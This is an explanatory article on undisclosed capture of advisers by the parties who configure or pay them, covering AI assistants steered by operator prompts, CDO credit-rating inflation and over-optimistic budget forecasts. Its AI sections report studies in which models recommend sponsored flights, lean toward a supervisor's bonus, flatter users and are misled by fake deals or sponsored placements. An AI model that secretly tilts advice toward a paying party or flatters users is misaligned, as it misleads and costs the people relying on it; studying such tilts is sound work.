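# Capture of AI advisory and forecasting systems by the parties who configure them

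## What it means for an adviser to be captured

An adviser is captured when its advice persistently favors a party that configures or pays for it, and the people who rely on the advice have not been clearly told. The term comes from the study of regulation, where a "captured" agency is one that has come to serve the industry it oversees. The problem has taken a new form with AI models, which recommend flights, compare products and answer questions about political parties. A company can change how they do this with a few lines of text that users never see.

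A traveller asks the AI assistant on a booking website for a flight from New York to Mumbai today. Two economy flights are available at nearly the same times, one costing between 500 and 699 and the other between 1,200 and 1,500. The assistant recommends the more expensive one. The website has instructed it to favour certain airlines, whose tickets earn the site a commission. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, and most of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In one version the instructions also stated the commission, at 1, 10 or 20% of the ticket price, but its size had no consistent effect on the recommendations. An instruction is enough to make a model favour the sponsored flight, even if only the website's owner has a financial motive.

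An *adviser* is any person, body or system whose recommendation, rating or forecast others rely on. A *configuring party* is anyone who can change how an adviser reaches its answers, such as a developer, a ministry or the sponsor of a clinical trial. An *operator* is a configuring party that deploys an AI model to users and writes its standing instructions. In this case, the operator is the booking website and the airlines are *sponsors*, parties that pay and that gain if the advice favours them. The operator and sponsor may be the same company, as when a shop's AI assistant promotes the shop's own brand. A *tilt* is a systematic shift of advice in one party's favour, away from the adviser's best estimate or the user's interest. *Capture* is a lasting tilt that results from a configuring party's power or money and that nobody discloses clearly to the people advised.

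The condition about plainness excludes much ordinary selling. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general-purpose assistant need have no reason to prefer one merchant's revenue, and that brands wanting sales should run a separate agent with an openly commercial role. Such an agent would be tilted but not captured, because its role is open. US federal guidance, quoted in Free Systems' *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, draws a similar line for politics by saying that developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find them. But disclosure is harder in conversation than on a results page. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) points out that a "sponsored" tag works on a ranked list because the reader can discount the item beside it, whereas an assistant that compresses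 ten options into one sentence leaves no separate item to tag.

### Points of configuration

*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) compares an AI adviser to a human consultant. The adviser draws information from its training data, its prompts and outside sources, and it pursues aims built in during training and deployment, which users do not directly control. Bias can enter at each stage, and control over the stages is spread among several parties.

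The developer chooses the training data, and users can inspect almost none of it. Late in 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, to reproduce a long document about its values. The document was not in the model's system prompt, and Anthropic confirmed that it had used the text in training. In January 2026 Anthropic published the full version, which *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) describes as more than ten times as long as the model's published system prompt. The episode shows that a large influence on a model can stay hidden until someone happens to find it, though nothing in it suggests that the model was biased toward whoever was paying for it.

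Developers then refine a model by training it to maximise a *reward*, a score given to its answers. The developer decides what earns a high score, and the user sees only the resulting behaviour. A reward that counted sales would tilt advice toward selling, but a reward chosen with good intentions can also distort advice. Immorlica and colleagues consider an adviser scored on how helpful it seems during the conversation, before the user has acted on the advice. Such a score favours striking, surprising points over balanced ones, and in their worked example a rational user gains nothing from the adviser even though it states only accurate facts.

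The *system prompt* contains the operator's standing instructions to the model, and the booking website put its preference for certain airlines there. Users usually cannot read it. The companies that develop the models limit what operators may do with it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that covers the company's own rules and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. Anthropic likewise gives its models guidance on weighing its own wishes against those of operators and users.

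A system prompt can tilt advice without containing any instruction to favour anyone. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut an investment. Two sentences in the prompt set whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and every version included an instruction to be objective. The chief executive would receive a bonus if short-term profit reached a target, and a cut would help to reach it. When the company was about to miss the target instead of just clearing it, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting a further 8.1% of the budget, against 4.3% for models reporting to the auditor. The statistical evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.065), but a follow-up makes it more believable, because models responded far more strongly when the bonus belonged to their own supervisor than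 when it belonged to another executive. Three of the eight models showed no significant lean.

Many assistants also search the web or a company's files before answering. The operator or search provider decides where they look, and website owners decide what they may read. Users can often see which sources an answer cites, but not which ones are missing. Before Japan's general election of February 2026, Miyazaki and Hall gave voter profiles to five models from three companies. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party for profiles with left-leaning views, according to APARC, Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* attributes this to news organisations increasingly blocking the programs that collect text for AI, while some campaign sites stay open. Nobody had to pay for this result, but a party that controlled the list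 of permitted sources could produce a similar one on purpose.

Before an adviser compares any options, someone has chosen which ones it will see and in what order. On a shopping platform, the platform makes that choice. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a test environment for AI agents that shop on a user's behalf, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best purchase 100% of the time, but only 63.3% of the time when sponsored products were placed near the top of the search results. This happened even though the environment labelled those slots as sponsored. Such a label might warn a person, but the user of a shopping agent may see only the purchase. The questions an assistant asks can also favour a sponsored product. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a platform that asks shoppers about the one feature on which the sponsored product excels. The shopper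 answers truthfully and the assistant ranks the products faithfully on those answers, but the feature the shopper cares about most never comes up.

Finally, filters are separate programs that check a draft answer and block or rewrite it. Both developers and operators can install them. A user may notice a refusal, but if a filter silently deleted every mention of a rival's lower price, the answer would still read smoothly, with no visible gap.

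### A simple model of a tilt

Let D be how much more a sponsored option is worth to the user than its rival. Suppose that across many decisions D follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so neither option is better on average. The adviser knows D but reports D + b, where b is the tilt. The user trusts the report and picks the sponsored option whenever the reported figure is above zero.

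The tilt changes the user's choice only when D lies between −b and 0, that is, when the sponsored option is slightly worse. For b = 0.25 the arithmetic is short, with Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and φ for its density:

- Share of choices that flip: Φ(0.25) − Φ(0) = 0.099, or about 10%.
- Average loss on each flipped choice: [φ(0) − φ(0.25)] / 0.099 = 0.12.

For comparison, the average gap between the two options, regardless of which is better, is 0.80. In every flipped choice, the two options are close in value, and the user loses no more than 0.25.

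If one unit is worth 100 dollars, nine users in ten lose nothing and the tenth loses about 12 dollars. Over a million purchases, users lose about 1.2 million dollars in total, while the sponsor's share of sales rises from 50% to 60%, a 20% increase in its sales. When b is small, the sponsor's extra sales rise in proportion to b and the users' total loss rises with the square of b, so halving the tilt keeps half of the extra sales and removes about three quarters of the users' loss. A patient sponsor therefore has good reason to prefer a slight tilt to a crude one like the Mumbai flight at twice the price, which anyone who saw both fares would question.

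A slight tilt is very hard to catch in a single case, because in a close call there are always reasonable arguments for either option. Even someone who already knew that the two options were evenly matched on average would need about 200 recommendations for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% share for one option from a fair 50% at the usual 5% significance level, and few people book 200 flights. The operator has enough recommendations, but it usually tests for sales, and Liu notes that a message steering a traveller to a worse, higher-commission hotel raises bookings just as a better match would. According to Liu, no one can currently measure whether a given travel assistant on the market steers its users, or by how much. In Liu's own simulation, messages written with the commission in view raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points over plain factual ones. That simulation used only cases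 near the traveller's threshold for accepting, where all the harm occurs in the model above, so the figure is not an estimate for bookings in general.

### Error, flattery and outside manipulation

Advisers also make mistakes that have nothing to do with who pays them. An honest but imprecise adviser makes random errors, which favour the sponsored option about as often as its rival. Honest errors can also run in one direction, as they did in the Japanese voting advice. An expensive recommendation is therefore weak evidence of capture. In a laboratory experiment that ProMarket describes, 265 people shopped for clothes on Amazon with 15 euros and kept what they did not spend. Those who took advice from chatbots tended to spend more without getting better goods, although the experimenters had told only one of the three chatbots to push expensive products. The News International's *AI Chatbots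 push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights averaging 198 dollars more to wealthy profiles than to poor ones. The article mentions no sponsor, and the model may have guessed that richer travellers would pay for comfort. Advice that changed when only the identity of the paying party changed would be stronger evidence of capture.

An adviser can be captured without a deliberate instruction like the booking website's. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) describes a shopping site that charges sellers a percentage of the price, so it earns more when customers choose more expensive versions. If staff keep whichever design brings in the most revenue, the site's advice can become biased without any of them intending it. Users lose as much as they would if the bias were deliberate, but unintended bias is harder to prove because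 it may leave only a pattern in the results, while an order leaves a document.

Flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy, shifts advice toward what each user wants to hear, whereas a sponsor's influence shifts it in the same direction for everyone. The two are harder to tell apart if a company rewards flattery because pleased users stay longer and bring in more money.

Outsiders can also bias advice without controlling the adviser's configuration. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports that nine models made 6,156 shopping trips and accepted an obviously fake offer in more than a third of them. According to XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers*, political parties already write their material with chatbots in mind. In such cases the operator may be a victim along with the user and has a strong incentive to fix the fault, which an operator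 that profits from biased advice lacks.

### Readers who correct for the tilt

In the simple model, a user who knows that b is 0.25 can subtract it from the adviser's report and choose perfectly. Users seldom know b, however, and someone who subtracts 0.25 from an honest adviser's report flips the same 10% of choices in the other direction, at the same average loss.

A reader who fully understands an adviser's incentives may still end up less informed because of them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Egorov and Sonin (2026) model an AI that knows more than the person it advises and whose objective combines accuracy with that person's perceived welfare. The AI therefore has an incentive to tilt its advice toward what the person would like to believe. Sophisticated readers expect this and filter out the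 predictable political tilt. They still learn less than they would from a neutral adviser, because the AI's messages also respond less to the facts, and readers can't recover information the messages never contained. Readers who underestimate the incentive do worse, because they mistake the tilt for evidence and their factual beliefs drift toward their politics. In the model, greater sophistication can improve how people interpret advice while making the advice itself less informative.

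The adviser in that model slants its advice toward the reader's wishes, so the model is a theory of flattery. Applying it to advice slanted toward whoever pays the adviser takes a further step, which an older result supports. In the model of advice that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, the adviser knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the listener to act as though it were somewhat higher. The listener knows the exact size of this bias and discounts precise claims, so the adviser can convey only a rough range. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses this theory to test AI models, includes the exact figures. The adviser can credibly distinguish at most seven ranges when the bias is 0.01 and only two when it is 0.12. In the second case, the listener can learn only whether the number is above or below 0.26.

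Credit ratings, official forecasts and clinical trials are useful precedents because anyone can later compare the advice with what happened, such as whether the borrower defaulted, whether the deficit was above or below the forecast, or whether the drug worked in later patients. Researchers also know who paid for the advice, so they can check whether the errors favour that party.

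## Credit ratings and the issuers who pay for them

A credit rating is a letter grade for the risk that a borrower will fail to repay a debt. The grades run from AAA, the safest, down through AA, A and BBB to D, which means default. Plus and minus signs divide most of them into finer steps called notches. BBB− and everything above it is *investment grade*. Many insurers, funds and banks are not allowed to buy debt rated lower, or must hold more capital against it, so a rating affects both who can buy a bond and its price.

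The borrower, or issuer, usually chooses the agency and pays for the rating, an arrangement called *issuer-pays*. The agency is the adviser, the issuer is its sponsor, and investors rely on the result. The arrangement is public, but investors can't see whether the fee has raised a particular grade, or by how much. Much of the evidence on this comes from a type of security that collapsed in the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

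### How a pool of loans becomes AAA debt

To create a *collateralized debt obligation* (CDO), an investment bank sets up a company that sells notes to investors and uses the money to buy a pool of loans, bonds or mortgage securities. The notes come in layers called *tranches*. Income from the pool goes to the top tranche first, and losses fall on the bottom tranche first. If the top tranche makes up 70% of the deal, its holders lose nothing until the pool has lost more than 30% of its value. A pool of mediocre loans can therefore support a large amount of very safe debt, as long as the loans don't all default together.

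The rating agency's model estimates how large the top tranche can be. Griffin and Tang (2009) describe the procedure in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* The model simulates the pool's losses many times, using assumptions about how often loans default, how much lenders recover and how correlated defaults are. It then finds the loss that the pool should exceed with only a very small probability, which Fitch set at 0.08% for a AAA rating over seven years. If that loss is 30% of the pool, 70% of the deal can be rated AAA under the model. A separate cash-flow analysis checks that the tranche would still receive its payments after such a loss.

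Issuers wanted the AAA share to be as large as possible, because BBB tranches had to pay investors about 2.56 percentage points a year more than AAA tranches. Between 1997 and 2007, 84.1% of rated CDO debt by value was AAA, compared with 11.6% of corporate bonds. The assets in the pools had an average rating of BB+, which is below investment grade.

### How an issuer obtained a rating

An investment bank, acting for the issuer, designed the deal. The agencies gave the bank free access to their rating software, so it often knew the model's result before it asked for a rating. It could adjust the size of the tranches until the deal barely qualified for the rating it wanted.

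The bank then sent an outline to a business manager at one or more agencies. The business manager forwarded it to an analytical manager, and the two sides of the agency decided whether to take the job. Analysts and bankers discussed the assumptions, sometimes over several rounds. A committee at the agency set the final rating, which could differ from the model's result. The prospectus often made the sale conditional on particular ratings from particular agencies, so a bank that failed to get them had to redesign the deal.

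A bank that disliked the likely rating could also pay a small fee to break the contract and go to another agency. Until the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, investors might never learn of the rating it had rejected. Eric Kolchinsky, who had managed the Moody's team for one large class of CDOs, told the US inquiry into the crisis that he managed to refuse just one particularly questionable deal. The banker took it to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

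### Adjustments beyond the model

Griffin and Tang obtained one agency's data on 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. They kept the agency anonymous but identified it as S&P in a later paper. They built a simple simulation using the agency's assumptions, and its results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the agency's model, which suggests that the agency's model was fairly standard. The AAA share that the agency's model allowed had a correlation of only 0.49 with the share that the agency granted.

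The *adjustment* is the difference between the two shares. It increased the amount of AAA debt in 84% of deals, and the average increase was 12.1 percentage points. The weakest deals, those for which the model allowed the least AAA debt, had the largest adjustments.

| Deals | AAA share allowed by the model | Adjustment | AAA share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 916 CDOs | 63.4% | +12.1 points | 75.5% |
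| Weakest fifth | 42.6% | +26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Strongest fifth | about 85% | about 0 | 85.3% |
| Weakest fifth of CDOs built from other CDOs | 29% | +47 points | 76% |

This pattern is partly arithmetic: if most deals end up with roughly three quarters of their debt at AAA, those that start lowest must receive the largest adjustments. But such similar final shares are a strange result for a rating system, since the share should depend heavily on how risky each pool is.

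The agency could have had good reasons to depart from its model. Agencies say they also consider the experience of the CDO's manager, insurance on the notes and access to emergency cash. Griffin and Tang tested measures of all three, which together explained almost none of the remaining variation in the adjustments. A strong result in the cash-flow analysis could also have justified a bigger AAA tranche, but in the 408 deals where they could check this, stronger results went with smaller adjustments. They could not rule out a factor missing from their data.

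Deals that received large adjustments later suffered worse downgrades than others with similar features. When the regression results are converted to odds, an extra 10 points of adjustment went with roughly 20 to 40% higher odds of a more severe downgrade, depending on what else the analysis controlled for. This makes a benign explanation less likely, because deals with large adjustments should have held up better than similar deals if the adjustments had reflected sound private knowledge.

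Griffin and Tang also found that the agency published the maximum default probability it allowed for each grade, but until April 2007 generally entered a higher one in its model for AAA debt, equivalent to its standard for AA. This added about 2.7 percentage points to the AAA share. Around April 1, 2007, most new deals began to meet the published standard, but the agency kept applying the looser one to older deals. The researchers searched for an announcement of the change and found none.

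Under the published standards and without the adjustments, the tranches sold as AAA would have earned BBB on average. The draft estimates the resulting overvaluation at about $86 billion across the sample. Griffin and Tang (2012), the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, keeps the 916 deals, the link between adjustments and downgrades, and the BBB result. It also reports that 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs before April 2007 met only the AA standard. The 84%, the 12.1 points and the figures for the weakest deals come from the 2009 draft.

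Most of the tilt therefore entered after the model had produced its result. An outsider with a copy of the software could have confirmed that it was conventional and still missed most of what was wrong with the ratings. Finding the tilt required comparing the model's result with the final rating for each deal.

### Shopping and catering

Issuers can get inflated ratings even from honest agencies by *rating shopping*, which means getting ratings from several agencies and publishing only the highest. Suppose two agencies estimate the right grade without bias, but each makes an independent random error with a standard deviation of one notch. The higher of their two ratings is on average 0.56 notches too high. With three agencies, the highest is on average 0.85 notches too high. In *rating catering*, an agency instead relaxes its own standards to win or keep the business.

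Shopping and catering call for different remedies. Investors can correct for shopping if they know how many agencies the issuer approached, and so how much selection took place. Knowing that number doesn't help them correct for catering, because the agency has changed the rating itself.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) tried to separate the two in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* Among 2,790 CDOs, tranches rated AAA by both S&P and Moody's defaulted more often than those rated AAA by only one of them. If the agencies had kept to their standards, deals with both ratings should have been safer. Investors evidently thought they were, because they accepted lower yields on them.

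The researchers could see both agencies' assumptions for 716 of the deals. The agencies differed by an average of 30.3% on the probability of default and 57.2% on the correlation between defaults. These differences were large enough to change the size of the AAA tranche by 10.5%, but the final ratings almost always matched. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P adjusted its own result upward by about 7%. When S&P's model was the more generous, Moody's adjusted its result upward by about 3.5%. After the crash, each agency downgraded more heavily the deals it had originally assessed as riskier than its rival had, which shows that the analysts' first estimates contained useful information that the published ratings left out.

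This is good evidence of catering, though shopping still plays a part, because an agency has a reason to match its rival only if the issuer can take its business to that rival. The researchers caution that their regressions simplify how the two agencies influenced each other. Two of the researchers also have a commercial interest in the subject. Griffin and Nickerson (2020) disclose that they consult on credit ratings with a firm that Griffin owns.

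Competition may therefore make ratings worse. According to Griffin and colleagues, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch grew into a serious competitor in corporate bonds, Moody's and S&P inflated their ratings and the overall quality of those ratings fell. They found no support for shopping as the explanation. In most markets, a new competitor pushes suppliers to improve because customers can leave a bad one. Here the customer is the issuer, which may leave an agency for rating it accurately. Other research on corporate bonds found some shopping near the investment-grade line, so both practices probably occur.

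### What happens when the payment changes

Issuers paid for nearly all of the CDO ratings above, so those studies can't show what the same agencies would have done if someone else had paid. The 1970s allow a closer comparison. Agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging corporate issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974, so for a few years both companies rated the same bonds while only Moody's charged the issuers.

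*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings with Moody's before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. S&P's ratings were on average lower than Moody's while investors paid, but they rose and closed the gap once issuers did. The increase appeared among bonds that promised higher fees, where S&P had more to gain from leniency, and among bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more need of it. If S&P had simply been correcting ratings that were too severe, the increase should not have depended on the fee.

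More recent evidence comes from India, where rules introduced in 2010 made agencies disclose what issuers paid them for other services, such as consulting. In *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, Baghai and Becker (2018) used these disclosures to compare different agencies' ratings of the same company in the same year. Agencies that also sold the company other services rated it 0.3 notches higher on average than agencies that did not. The more a company paid an agency for these services, the higher that agency tended to rate it.

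Baghai and Becker looked at defaults to check whether the higher ratings agencies gave their consulting clients were accurate. They would be if companies bought consulting from the agency that already understood them best and rightly thought well of them. Among companies with the same rating, those that had bought other services from the agency defaulted more often over the following year, and the difference grew with the amount they had paid.

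Baghai and Becker, however, mention a small US study that found no statistically significant link between rating fees and ratings, although its margins of error were wide. The Indian agencies were also already working under disclosure rules, which may have restrained them.

### The case for honest error

The agencies' main defence was that they had made the same mistake as everyone else. S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that virtually no one, from homeowners to regulators, had anticipated what was happening. In *Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) discussed the possibility that the models failed to allow for defaults across the whole economy at once. They found some signs of ratings shopping, but doubted that it had caused the collapse, because most of the securities in their sample had two or three ratings.

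*When AAA Satisfies Nothing* (2026) extends the defence by asking whether anyone, even without a conflict of interest, could have met the AAA standard with the information available at the time. If safe and unsafe tranches look much alike when the agency rates them, no method can separate them beyond a certain point. The standard is also very hard to check against experience. At Fitch's default probability of 0.08% over seven years, a group of 916 AAA tranches should have fewer than one default on average, so a few years without defaults are little evidence that the ratings are right.

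The CDO data support part of this defence. Deals backed mostly by mortgage securities received the smallest adjustments, 8.1 points on average, but 78.6% of their AAA tranches had been downgraded by July 2009. Deals backed by corporate loans received the largest, 16.0 points, and only 30.0% of their AAA tranches had been downgraded by then, though downgrades in that group had only recently begun in large numbers. The assets in the pool clearly mattered a great deal, and the agencies would probably have faced a wave of downgrades even if they had made no adjustments.

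In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two departments of the same agency. The department that rated new deals made more favourable assumptions about them than the department that monitored them afterwards, which had different financial incentives. The deals with the more favourable assumptions were also more likely to be downgraded later. A poor model can't explain why the two departments disagreed in a predictable direction. Weak skill is a poor explanation too, since unskilled analysts should sometimes make a tranche too small, and 84% of the adjustments made the tranche larger.

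Regulation may also encourage inflated ratings. If a high rating lets an insurer or bank hold less capital, the buyer may want a high rating whether or not it is accurate. Economists have shown in theory that this alone can lead agencies to inflate ratings. Baghai and Becker's results partly fit this explanation, because consulting fees had an especially large effect near BBB− and other thresholds used in regulation and contracts. Fees can still influence ratings in such a market, since the issuer wants a generous rating and the investor has little reason to object.

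Bad models and a shared failure to see housing risk probably explain most of the scale of the losses, but not why the errors favored the agencies' commercial interests.

### After the settlements

Investigators uncovered few explicit orders to inflate ratings. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the agencies, examined more than two million emails and found only a handful of embarrassing ones. In the best known, an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

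The US Department of Justice sued S&P in 2013, alleging that its relationships with investment banks had influenced its ratings. S&P settled for $1.375 billion in February 2015, and Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million in January 2017. S&P acknowledged in its settlement that the likely effect on its business with issuers had partly determined how it tested and introduced updates to its CDO model. This admission documents commercial influence on the model, but the evidence for such influence on individual adjustments remains statistical.

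Both companies renewed their commitment to impartial ratings. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana tested whether the companies' behaviour changed, using corporate loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. In 2005, for example, Disney arranged a loan facility of 2.25 billion dollars. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost it nothing, but a further step to A− would have added as much as 225,000 dollars a year in interest. An agency that cares only about credit risk should ignore that difference in cost.

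The agencies were less likely to downgrade a borrower when a downgrade would cost it more. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, a downgrade in any given quarter was 26% less likely than average. Shopping can't easily explain this, because the borrower had already chosen its agencies when it took out the loan. The agencies showed the same reluctance after a sharp fall in commodity prices publicly damaged some borrowers, which suggests that the pattern didn't arise just because companies with more to lose were better at hiding bad news.

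They found that the pattern was largely stable from 2001 to 2016, with no sign of weakening after the settlements. That period ends just before Moody's settled, so the result applies mainly to S&P. The banks that made the loans seem to have understood the problem. They charged higher interest where a downgrade would be costly, and they sold those loans more often and more quickly. The funds that later bought the loans did not demand the same compensation, so the cost fell on the investors who knew least about the conflict.

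### Private ratings of insurers' holdings

The current dispute is about *private letter ratings*, which go only to the issuer and a small group of investors, often under a confidentiality agreement. US life insurers use them for loans and complex securities that do not trade publicly, and insurance regulators use them to determine how much capital the insurer must set aside. For a $100 million bond, the requirement is about $1.5 million at BBB and more than twice that at BB+, one notch below investment grade.

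In *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School found that debt with a private rating was about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as debt with the same public rating, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. That amounts to a difference of two to three notches. Life insurers held about $481 billion of privately rated assets at the end of 2025, or 12% of their rated credit, up from less than 2% in 2018. If the ratings had matched the assets' performance, the insurers would have needed about $4.5 billion more capital.

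The agencies reject these conclusions. Morningstar DBRS called the paper "severely flawed" and objected that it treats all the agencies as one group. The data do not identify which agency rated the debt that lost money. KBRA's *Private Credit* (2026), a reply from another of the three agencies that supply most of these ratings, is subtitled "Much Ado About Nothing". KBRA maintains that it applies the same standards to private and public ratings. The loss rates were also below 1%, in fairly calm years. Privately rated assets may be harder to assess, so although a higher loss rate shows that the ratings were too generous, it does not show why.

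There is better evidence about what insurers wanted. Drexler and Polacek (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found in *Market Knows Best* that life insurers sharply increased their use of private ratings after a proposed change in capital charges, including those most affected by it. Much of the work has gone to smaller agencies. Institutional Investor cites International Monetary Fund figures showing that the three largest agencies rated roughly 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by specialised firms rose from roughly 2,000 to about 7,000. The chair of the Swiss bank UBS has accused insurers of shopping for ratings, and some insurers now avoid the smaller agencies because of the scrutiny, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* (2025).

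Drexler and Polacek write that the investor pays for a private letter rating. Having investors pay is a common proposal for removing the conflict of interest that arises when issuers pay, but an insurer that needs less capital when the rating is high has a similar reason to want a high rating. Its policyholders bear the risk, and they neither choose the agency nor see the rating.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which sets common standards for state insurance regulators in the US, ran the most direct test so far. It compared its own staff's ratings of 109 securities with the private ratings those securities later received. The private ratings were three notches higher on average. Comparing two ratings of the same security avoids the objection that private and public debt are different, though the sample was small and the staff may have been too strict. After the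 industry protested, the NAIC withdrew the report for further editing and has not published a new version. In August 2024 it gave itself the power to challenge individual ratings. It planned to start using that power in January 2026 but then delayed the start. By June 2026 it was consulting the industry on a process that could bar agencies whose ratings repeatedly proved unreliable.

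## Official forecasts adjusted to meet a political target

A rating agency is a separate company from the borrower that pays it, but a finance ministry often forecasts the budget deficit itself. Parliament, lenders and sometimes foreign governments use that forecast to judge the ministry's plans, so the ministry is both the configuring party and the one that gains. It receives no fee, but a favourable forecast lets the government avoid raising taxes or cutting spending.

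### How one assumption moves a budget

To forecast the deficit as a share of GDP, a ministry first assumes a rate of economic growth. Growth determines incomes and profits, and so how much tax the government will collect. The ministry then subtracts that revenue from the government's planned spending and divides the difference by expected GDP.

Suppose a country has a deficit ceiling of 3% of GDP. Next year's spending is already fixed, and tax receipts rise in step with the economy. The ministry expects the economy to grow by 1%, but it could publish a forecast of 2%. Amounts are in billions of euros.

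| | Best estimate | Published forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 1% | 2% |
| GDP | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Tax receipts | 446 | 450.5 |
| Spending | 480 | 480 |
| Deficit | 34 | 29.5 |
| Deficit as a share of GDP | 3.4% | 2.9% |

The forecast deficit is now below the ceiling, though the government has not changed its tax or spending plans. If the economy grows by 1% after all, the deficit will be 3.4% and the ministry can blame disappointing growth.

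Real budgets respond to growth similarly. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, found that each extra point of growth relative to the forecast improved the budget balance by about half a point of GDP. An extra point of forecast growth is also hard to challenge, because the one-year growth forecasts Frankel studied typically missed by more than two points, even after allowing for whether the economy was in a boom or a slump.

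### Forecasts in 33 countries

Frankel, an economist at Harvard, compared official forecasts from 33 countries with actual results. On average, the forecasts were too optimistic about both growth and budget balances, and more so the further ahead they looked. The last column below multiplies the average growth error by Frankel's estimate of its effect on the budget.

| Years ahead | Growth too high by | Budget balance too high by | Share of the budget error due to growth |
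|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.4 points | 0.2% of GDP | about 0.2 |
| Two | 1.1 points | 0.8% of GDP | about 0.6 |
| Three | 1.8 points | 1.5% of GDP | about 0.9 |

Growth explains nearly all of the error at one year but only about 60% at three years, so governments must also have been too optimistic about other things, such as their ability to hold down spending.

American and British budget forecasts for three years ahead were too optimistic by around 3% of GDP, roughly the size of the two countries' actual deficits, which means both governments kept predicting that the deficit would disappear. In 2001 the White House forecast surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which helped it persuade Congress to pass tax cuts and spending increases. The ten-year outlook soon swung to a deficit of about the same size.

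Forecasts were more optimistic in booms. When output was 1% above its long-run trend, the budget forecast for two years ahead was too optimistic by a further 0.26% of GDP. Governments also expected slumps to end sooner than they did.

The three-year figures need some caution because they come from fewer than half as many forecasts as the one-year figures, and more than nine in ten of the three-year forecasts are European. Part of the increase at longer horizons may therefore reflect which governments publish forecasts three years ahead.

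### Why a ceiling can make the forecast worse

Countries that use the euro agreed, in the Stability and Growth Pact, to keep their deficits within 3% of GDP. Frankel found that this rule made their forecasts less careful, especially in booms. When a euro country's output was 1% above trend, its two-year budget forecast was too optimistic by a further 0.5% of GDP, about twice the figure for the whole sample.

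The rule's influence shows most clearly in how rarely governments forecast a deficit above its 3% limit. Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, found only one case before the financial crisis in which a euro government forecast a deficit above the limit two years ahead. Actual deficits showed no similar cutoff at 3%, and euro countries exceeded the limit more often than the other countries in the study.

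The extra optimism came mainly from governments that were already over the limit. When they forecast the following year, they erred on the optimistic side by 1.7% of GDP more than European governments outside the euro with equally large deficits. For forecasts two years ahead, the difference was over 2% of GDP, though that estimate is less certain. Much of the rest of the time, euro and non-euro governments made errors of similar size.

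A government facing a forecast deficit of 3.4% can cut spending and lose support now, or assume more growth and face no consequences until the results arrive. No one can prove on the day of publication that a growth forecast is biased. Some rules try to be fairer by targeting the *structural* deficit, which leaves out the effects of booms and slumps, but then a government can blame any shortfall on a slump. The pact's main penalty was also a weak deterrent, because fining a government that could not reduce its deficit would have increased the deficit.

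Long-range forecasts are the easiest to adjust, partly because the distant future is more uncertain and partly because nobody can check them for years. By the time anyone can compare a three-year forecast with the result, the ministry has published newer ones. In 2000 the Greek government forecast a deficit below 2% of GDP in one year, below 1% in two and a surplus in three. The actual deficit was 4 to 5%. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013), Greece responded by changing its forecasts instead of its policies, and every year for the next decade it again predicted steady improvement.

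By contrast, Frankel found that countries in their last five years before joining the euro had inflated growth forecasts but showed no sign of over-optimism about the budget. This is probably because admission depended on actual deficits, so an optimistic budget forecast would not have helped them join. Frankel adds that the pressure to qualify may have affected the deficits these countries reported as well as their actual deficits.

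National rules also seem to curb over-optimism better than the pact does. Among euro countries already over the 3% limit, Frankel and Schreger found much less over-optimism in those with strong budget rules of their own. They found a similar difference where an independent fiscal institution published its own budget forecasts. But countries that care about honest forecasts may simply be more likely to adopt such arrangements. Even a rule that distorts forecasts may still restrain deficits somewhat.

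### Optimism, ambition and caution

Governments may have believed their forecasts. To test this, Frankel and Schreger compared official forecasts with those of private forecasters, who had no deficit ceiling to meet. Two years ahead, official growth forecasts were too high by 1.15 percentage points on average, and private ones by 0.99. For the budget balance, the errors were 0.66% of GDP for official forecasts and 0.49% for private ones. Most of the error was common to both groups, which suggests that much of it was honest. However, private forecasters may have relied on what governments told them.

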